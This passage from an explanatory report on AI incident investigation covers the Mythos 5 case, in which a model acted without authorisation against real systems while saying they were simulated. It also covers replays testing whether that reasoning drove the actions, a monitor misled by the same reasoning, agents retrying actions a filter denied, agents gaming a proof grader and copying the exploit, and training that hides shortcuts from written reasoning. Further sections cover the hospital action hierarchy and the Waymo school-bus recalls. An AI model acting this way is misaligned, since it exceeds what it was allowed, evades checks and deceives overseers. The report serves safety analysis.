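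The open connection was necessary for the intrusion, but not for this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions there.

### Why written reasoning is not proof

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators naturally read it first. Anthropic's July account relied heavily on this reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

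One reason was how the model treated evidence. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated results as real in only 1% of its actions.

Replays with edited evidence are a stronger test of whether a stated reason influenced the actions. Anthropic ran them for three of the incidents.

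| Model | Reason it gave | Change in the replay | Effect on its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Signs that the system was real | No clear change |
| Mythos 5 | | An outright statement that the system was real | It always dropped its original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| Internal research model | The internet was a replica | Reasoning that began by stating the target was real | It stopped in 100% of replays, up from 5.5% |
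| Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Proof that the company was an established business | Almost none: it acted against the company in 67% of replays, down from 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | | A notice that access was not permitted | It acted against the company in 23% of replays |

The results for Opus 4.7 fit the stated reason, since the model had already accepted that the company was real and only evidence about permission made a difference. The results for Mythos 5 fit much less well. When it was choosing its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without the added signs and 88% with them, but it went ahead in about 45% either way. "The model believed it was in a simulation" is therefore a poor entry for the chart, and "The model continued unless told outright that the target was real" is better supported.

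Follow-up questions have similar limits. An admission of possible harm appeared in 13% of Mythos 5's answers, but in 27% when the question came with a promise that the operators would not read the answer. Anthropic also looked for unstated doubts in the model's internal activity and found only weak signs of them.

The replays have weaknesses too. Another Claude model had to invent some of the tool results, and each replay started from a history that already contained the model's earlier actions.

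### The same case as an event tree

An event tree for these incidents could start from "a model in a security test can reach the real internet". Each column below is one path through the tree.

| Branch | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 | Early Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone find the open connection before the run? | No | No | No | No |
| Did the model recognise that the outside system was real? | Briefly, then dismissed it | Yes, but late | Yes | No |
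| Did it stop for that reason? | No | Yes | No | |
| What ended the attack? | The session timed out | The model's own decision | The company's system stopped responding | The run used up its token budget |

The tree has no branch for whether the agent could end the task, and two of the incidents suggest it needs one. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the harness made the command fail. The internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. When Anthropic replayed that moment with a working way to end the task, the model used it every time, within four turns.

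In July, Anthropic called it notable that its most recent model had stopped by itself. The replays make this less reassuring, because the research model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. The path Mythos 5 took was more typical of it. In replays from the moment Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it held back only about 23% of the time, while the newer Mythos 5.1 held back about 85% of the time. Replays can thus supply the branch probabilities a tree needs, but only for one point in one run.

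### Where event trees strain

An event tree has a fixed set of branches, and a barrier that works ends the dangerous path. But an agent that meets a barrier can look for a way around it. Anthropic tested a filter that would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, and found that the model often responded with a similar action, which the filter usually denied too. Because the path can continue after the filter blocks an action, an analyst should add the question "what did the agent try next?" or replace the branch with "did the filter block every attempt?".

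The probability at a branch also depends on what the agent has just done. In the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, and 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

Separate branches can share a cause. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, would have flagged only about 1% of the Mythos 5 actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The argument that everything was simulated had affected the monitor as well as the model, so their failures were not independent.

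A loop gives the agent many chances to stop, but these chances help less when its decisions are correlated. If the research model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If all its decisions depended on the same reading of the situation, the chance could stay near 5.5%. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

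An analyst can give each phase of a run a single branch, such as "did the agent stop at any time before it entered an outside system?", and estimate the branch's probability from complete runs. The analyst then doesn't have to assume anything about how the steps within a phase are related.

### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

Nineteen of the 35 developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed said that agents make the problem of inaccurate models worse, because errors compound over many turns. People often illustrate this with a short calculation. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 50 steps without an error with probability

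$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

This is the probability of success only if errors are independent and nobody repairs them. If the agent notices and corrects half of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.5% per step, and the agent succeeds 78% of the time. Or suppose that 90% of tasks cause no errors, while on the other 10% the agent errs at one step in ten. The average is still one error per 100 steps, but the agent succeeds on about 90% of tasks because the errors are concentrated in the rest.

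Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long run can result from errors as well as cause them.

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often agents repair their errors. In the 95 failed runs, something flagged a problem 31% of the time, but no response removed the error. Because the sample included only failed runs, it would have missed any run in which the agent repaired its error and then succeeded.

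### Finding the decisive step automatically

Reading thousands of actions is slow, so researchers have tried to have language models find the step that caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let $Z$ be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run $\tau$ with the mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The decisive step is

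$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1,\; Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}.$$

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure of 15–30% of their labels.

In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) improved on the first results by working out which earlier outputs each step used, then tracing errors through these links. They tested their method on Who&When and on part of a larger successor, Who&When Pro.

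| Benchmark | Method | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | A 2026 model reads the whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When | DeFA with the same 2026 model | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro (300 text runs) | DeFA with the same 2026 model | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Reading the whole log was almost as good as DeFA at getting within three steps of the labelled error (68.5% against 71.7%). That is enough for an investigator who only wants to know where to start reading.

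The 80.3% needs more caution. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro were produced by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the cases in which the run then failed. This makes the cause known, but inserted errors can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that looks at one step at a time and so cannot check a step against the rest of the run. It still found 95–100% of the inserted errors in the two systems whose logs include reasoning. In one of these systems, the written reasoning stopped after the error in 310 of 311 runs.

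A method's accuracy on inserted errors can differ from its accuracy on the natural errors that occur in real accidents. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao's word-based classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while the older model GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5% respectively. *VERSE* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a tool that improves agent software. The tool named the exact step in 36.9% of 1,354 runs with an inserted fault. In 208 failed runs that people had annotated, its first choice matched a flagged step in 22.6% of runs, against 9.7% for a random guess.

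A failure may not have a single correct cause. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts' first labels agreed at 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible causes, and that asking a model several times reveals more of them. An investigator can treat the model's answers as candidates and test each one by replay.

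These methods can only choose a step from the run. In the Mythos 5 case they might reasonably pick one of actions 60–69, where the model committed to its plan, but not the open connection, the missing list of permitted systems or the lack of live monitoring. The definition also assumes that the agent behaves correctly after the correction, but an agent looking for any route to its goal might make the same mistake again twenty actions later.

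### When agents copy one another

In a team of agents, one agent's output is part of another's context, so the cause of an agent's behaviour may be in another agent's log. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a weakness in the automatic grader, and the platform added that agent's fraudulent proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques. The group soon counted all 34 remaining problems as solved.

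In a separate 2026 incident, agents shared exploits on a message board. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, it is unclear how strongly the behaviour spread, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

An event tree that treats the agents as independent can be badly wrong about such a team. Suppose each of ten agents has a 2% chance of cheating on its own initiative. The chance that at least one cheats is about 18%, and the chance that all ten do is practically zero if they are independent. But if the other nine see the first agent's cheating accepted and each then has a 90% chance of copying it, all ten will cheat about 7% of the time.

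A chart for a team of agents needs one row per agent, with an arrow wherever one agent read something another had written, including files in shared storage. The investigator can then replay the agent that read the message or file with that item removed. If the agent still cheats about as often, the arrow does not belong on the chart as a cause.

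## Choosing corrective actions that hold

Once investigators know what caused a failure, someone has to decide what to change. There are usually several options, such as an assistant's access, its training data, or the time a reviewer had for each case. Hospitals have a method for choosing among such changes but have often chosen weak ones, and both facts are well documented.

### The action hierarchy

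The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital network, developed its action hierarchy in 2001 by adapting a ranking that other industries had used for decades to protect workers. The hierarchy ranks actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) recommends the hierarchy to all hospitals.

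| Strength | Kinds of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Physical changes, parts that fit only one way, simpler or standardised processes | Drip tubing that cannot connect to the wrong machine |
| Intermediate | Redundancy, more staff, software alerts, checklists | Two nurses calculate a high-risk dose independently |
| Weaker | Double checks, warnings, new policies, training | One person calculates a dose and another reviews the calculation |

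The last two examples look almost the same, but a reviewer who has seen the first answer is more likely to repeat its mistake.

Under the guidance, every investigation should produce at least one stronger or intermediate action, and none should name human error as a root cause. Retraining a nurse who made a mistake may stop that nurse from repeating it, but it won't stop the next nurse who works in the same conditions from making it.

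### How often investigations end in weak actions

Researchers have used the hierarchy to grade investigators' recommendations. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) covered every investigation of the most serious incidents in public hospitals in Victoria, Australia, over about five years. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) covered a sample of more recent investigations from three Australian states. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) looked at England's independent national investigators.

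| Study | Recommendations graded | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues | 1,137, from 227 investigations | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 1,006, from 300 investigations | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Peerally and colleagues | 39 | 0% | 8% | 92% |

In Victoria, 72% of investigations made no strong recommendation. In the later sample the figure was 80%, so there is no sign of improvement, although the samples are not directly comparable.

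Bowditch and colleagues connect the weak actions to what investigators look for. Nearly half of the contributing factors in their sample concerned the people involved, and an investigation that finds that someone made a mistake tends to recommend training. Peerally and colleagues found another reason. The English investigators cannot compel anyone to act, and some said they had softened recommendations after the receiving organisations called them unachievable. The National Patient Safety Foundation says a team should propose the most effective actions it can think of. Senior management can refuse them but has to record why.

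These studies grade actions by type, not by results. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (2023) reviewed 11 studies of hospital recommendations, and none had comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. In one of them, local managers rated 84% of completed actions as having made things better or much better, but their own opinion is weak evidence. The case for the hierarchy therefore rests mostly on engineering reasoning. For example, a connector that doesn't fit the wrong port prevents a misconnection even when the nurse is tired. That is a good argument, but it is still necessary to check whether a particular fix worked.

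### Ranking fixes for learned components

For a learned component, the equivalent question is how much a fix depends on a network or a person being right every time. The table ranks fixes this way for the invented assistant that could open 50,000 customer records and emailed one to the wrong person, with the strongest fix first.

| Action | Example | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the function or permission | The assistant can no longer send emails | Nobody restoring the access, and no other route out |
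| Add an independent physical or software limit | Ordinary software sends a record only to the address stored in it | A correct rule and correct stored addresses |
| Narrow the conditions of use | The assistant emails only customers with a single account | Telling reliably when the conditions hold |
| Retrain, with a regression test | Developers train it on cases of mistaken identity and rerun the old tests | The network generalising from the examples |
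| Add a filter | A classifier looks for other people's data in outgoing emails | The classifier recognising such data |
| Edit the prompt | "Always check whose record you are sending" | The same network following the instruction |
| Add a warning | A notice asks staff to check the recipient | A busy person reading it |
| "Monitor more closely" | Someone reviews a weekly sample | Someone noticing, after the email has gone |

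The actions in the first two rows rank highest because they work without anything unusual having to be recognised. Narrowing the conditions in which a system operates can be nearly as strong if the limits can be checked with a clock or a map. It is weaker if, for example, a car must recognise fog before it can avoid driving in it.

The ranking of retraining against filters is the most debatable. Retraining can remove the error, whereas a filter leaves it in place and may fail on the same inputs as the model. But engineers can add or remove a filter in a day without changing anything else the model does. A filter that has caught 95% of new cases of the failure is a better fix than an untested retraining run.

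A prompt edit ranks below both because it relies on the network that made the mistake, and its effect can fade during a long task. When Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 run, the model stopped much less often once it had taken a few turns after the reminder.

Monitoring ranks last among corrective actions because it prevents harm only if someone can step in in time. It also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company still needs monitoring to find out whether its other fixes work.

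The ranking applies to typical versions of each action. A low rank is a reason to ask for better evidence before accepting a fix, but it does not replace that evidence.

### Why retraining can be weaker than it looks

Training a model on the reported cases may fix those cases and not others like them, so the hospital guidance's objection to retraining applies here in a different form. Retraining a model still seems much stronger than retraining a nurse, because every copy gets the new weights at once and the change is not lost through forgetting or staff turnover.

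Take the detector that misses 30% of cyclists with large loads. Suppose the reported accident involved a ladder, so developers add several hundred images of cyclists with ladders and retrain. The detector now misses only 3% of cyclists with ladders. If ladders make up a tenth of large loads and nothing else has improved, the miss rate for the whole class is

$$0.1 \times 3\% + 0.9 \times 30\% = 27.3\%.$$

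A test that uses only ladders shows a tenfold improvement, but the class has hardly changed.

Retraining changes weights that the network also uses for everything else, so it can damage other behaviour. Suppose retraining a detector to find more cyclists with large loads raises its miss rate for ordinary cyclists from 2% to 2.3%, and ordinary cyclists outnumber loaded ones 50 to 1. Among 100 loaded and 5,000 ordinary cyclists, the new version finds about 3 more loaded cyclists but misses 15 more ordinary ones, so it is worse overall by about 12 missed cyclists.

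A regression test, which reruns old cases to check that they still work, is supposed to catch this, but a small one will not. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.3% reliably takes about 37,000 independent images per version. Running both versions on the same images and looking only at those where they disagree usually takes fewer. The test images must also stay out of the training data, otherwise the test measures what the model has memorized.

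### A penalty that makes shortcuts harder to see

Training can also change the evidence of a problem more than it changes the problem itself. Suppose an investigator reads a coding model's written reasoning and finds plans to take shortcuts, which are ways to score well on a task without doing it properly. The model takes 100 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, and 90 of them are mentioned in its reasoning. Developers respond by retraining the model with a penalty for reasoning that mentions a shortcut.

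In the next 1,000 tasks, only 30 shortcuts appear in the model's reasoning, down from 90, so anyone counting them there will report a fall of two thirds. But the model may have learned partly to take fewer shortcuts and partly to leave them out of its reasoning. If it now takes another 30 that don't appear there, the total has fallen only from 100 to 60, and the number a reader cannot find has tripled from 10 to 30.

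Developers should therefore measure a fix by something that training did not reward or punish. For shortcuts in programming tasks, they could use hidden tests that only a proper solution passes.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo, a robotaxi company, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because the vehicles sometimes drove past stopped school buses. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The cars had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

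The defect therefore also arose because an update to one part disturbed another. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the defect. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, it installed an update that prioritized staying still for the bus over getting out of the way.

That corrective action is a software limit, which is close to the top of the ranking above, and it addressed the cause Waymo had found, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. No crash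 occurred.

A small fault tree shows how a sound fix can leave the problem in place. Let $V$ be "the car passes a school bus that is signalling", $I$ "the car decides that it is blocking the bus", $H$ "a remote assistant wrongly says the signals are off" and $O$ any other cause. Then

$$V = I + H + O.$$

The update targeted $I$. Waymo's recall report describes the defect partly by its mechanism, so the company could fix that mechanism completely while $V$ kept happening. Blaming the assistant would repeat the error the hospital guidance warns about, because the design let one wrong answer send the car past the bus.

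In November 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

Most of the Waymo school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after the software update, so violations continued, but this doesn't show whether the update reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, compared with almost a year afterwards. If 60% of the incidents came after the update, the monthly rate would still have fallen by about three quarters. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change because the total is hidden in the regulator's public filing, as Bot Mutiny's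 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. At the autumn 2025 rate, it would have received about 33 in the roughly 20 school weeks since then. If schools and police are still watching as carefully, something has improved a great deal. But the improvement came months after the November update, so the update can't be the only cause.

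### Checking that a fix worked

The National Patient Safety Foundation distinguishes two ways of measuring an action. A process measure shows that somebody carried it out, for example that all the vehicles received the update. An outcome measure shows that the harm became rarer. Waymo's recall report contains the first kind, and says that engineers validated the update before installing it, but sets no target for later violations. A full check needs both, and an investigator can plan it in five steps:

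1. **Define the class by the event, not the mechanism.** "The car passes a signalling school bus" would have covered the remote assistant's mistake. "The car moves because it thinks it is blocking the bus" would not.
2. **Collect new cases.** Someone who did not design the fix should write or record them, and nobody should use them for training. They should vary the details of the original failure, such as the load, the wording or the position of the bus. A separate set should cover ordinary behaviour that the fix might have damaged.
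3. **Set the acceptable rate before testing.**
4. **Run enough trials to detect the change.** Suppose a chatbot gave the wrong refund rule in 5% of relevant conversations and the target is below 0.5%. That takes about 600 new conversations without an error, or 950 with one. Twenty clean conversations would prove very little.
5. **Name one person and a date for the review.** The guidance advises against giving the job to a committee. The person should also know in advance what happens if the fix fails, and should repeat the check after every update to the model or the software around it.

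Tests before release cannot replace counting failures in actual use. Waymo received its 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, about 1.6 a week. At that rate, and with the same amount of driving, two school weeks without a citation would be fair evidence that the update had some effect. Showing a reduction of at least 90% would take about 18 school weeks without a citation. Waymo filed its recall report about three weeks after finishing the update, and the January incident happened eight weeks after Waymo finished it.

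Citations are easy to count, but they miss violations that no camera or police officer sees. Miles driven are also a poor denominator. NHTSA put the fleet's total at about two million a week in autumn 2025, but most of those miles involve no school bus. Dividing the number of times cars passed a signalling bus by the number of times they met one would give a rate that school holidays and a growing fleet do not distort.

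Companies also tend to act just after an unusually bad period, which makes almost any fix look good. Suppose a service averages four serious complaints a month and managers order a fix after a month with nine. Even if the fix does nothing, the next month will probably still have about four complaints, a fall of more than half. Managers should compare complaints after the fix with the average over a longer period before it.

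### When a weak action should come first

Strong actions often take time, and the harm continues in the meantime. Suppose a chatbot gives ten harmful replies a week, and engineers need eight weeks to build a limit that would stop nearly all of them. A prompt edit that they can release today would prevent 60%, reducing the number of harmful replies users receive before the limit is ready from 80 to 32. It would be a mistake to reject the edit because it ranks low.

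The hospital guidance accepts weaker actions as temporary measures until stronger ones are ready. It adds that training and policies are often necessary anyway, because people need to know what the organisation expects of them. OpenAI's instruction to keep goblins out of its coding tool was a reasonable stopgap.

The stopgap may become permanent. Once the prompt edit has cut complaints by 60%, the limit no longer looks urgent, and the engineers assigned to it move to other work. Giving the stopgap an expiry date helps, because someone then has to either install the stronger action by that date or explain to senior management why the weak one is enough.

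A quick action can still be a strong one, though. A hospital may need months to replace its doors, but a software company can often withdraw a permission or a feature within minutes. For learned components, the strongest action may therefore also be the fastest, although it means losing the function. OpenAI's return to an earlier version of GPT-4o during the sycophancy episode was a partial example.

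Waymo has handled this choice in different ways. When its cars were at risk of driving into standing water on faster roads, it tightened the weather limits on where they could operate and updated their maps. NHTSA records that all affected vehicles had these interim measures by 20 April 2026, while the final remedy was still in development. In the school-bus case, Austin's school district had asked the company to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to.

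Such a pause would have needed only a clock and a map, and it would have worked whatever the cause turned out to be. Waymo would also have lost some of its busiest hours. ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* (2025) reported that the vehicles would stay on the road. The car in the January incident passed the bus at about 7:55 on a Monday morning, while children were getting on.
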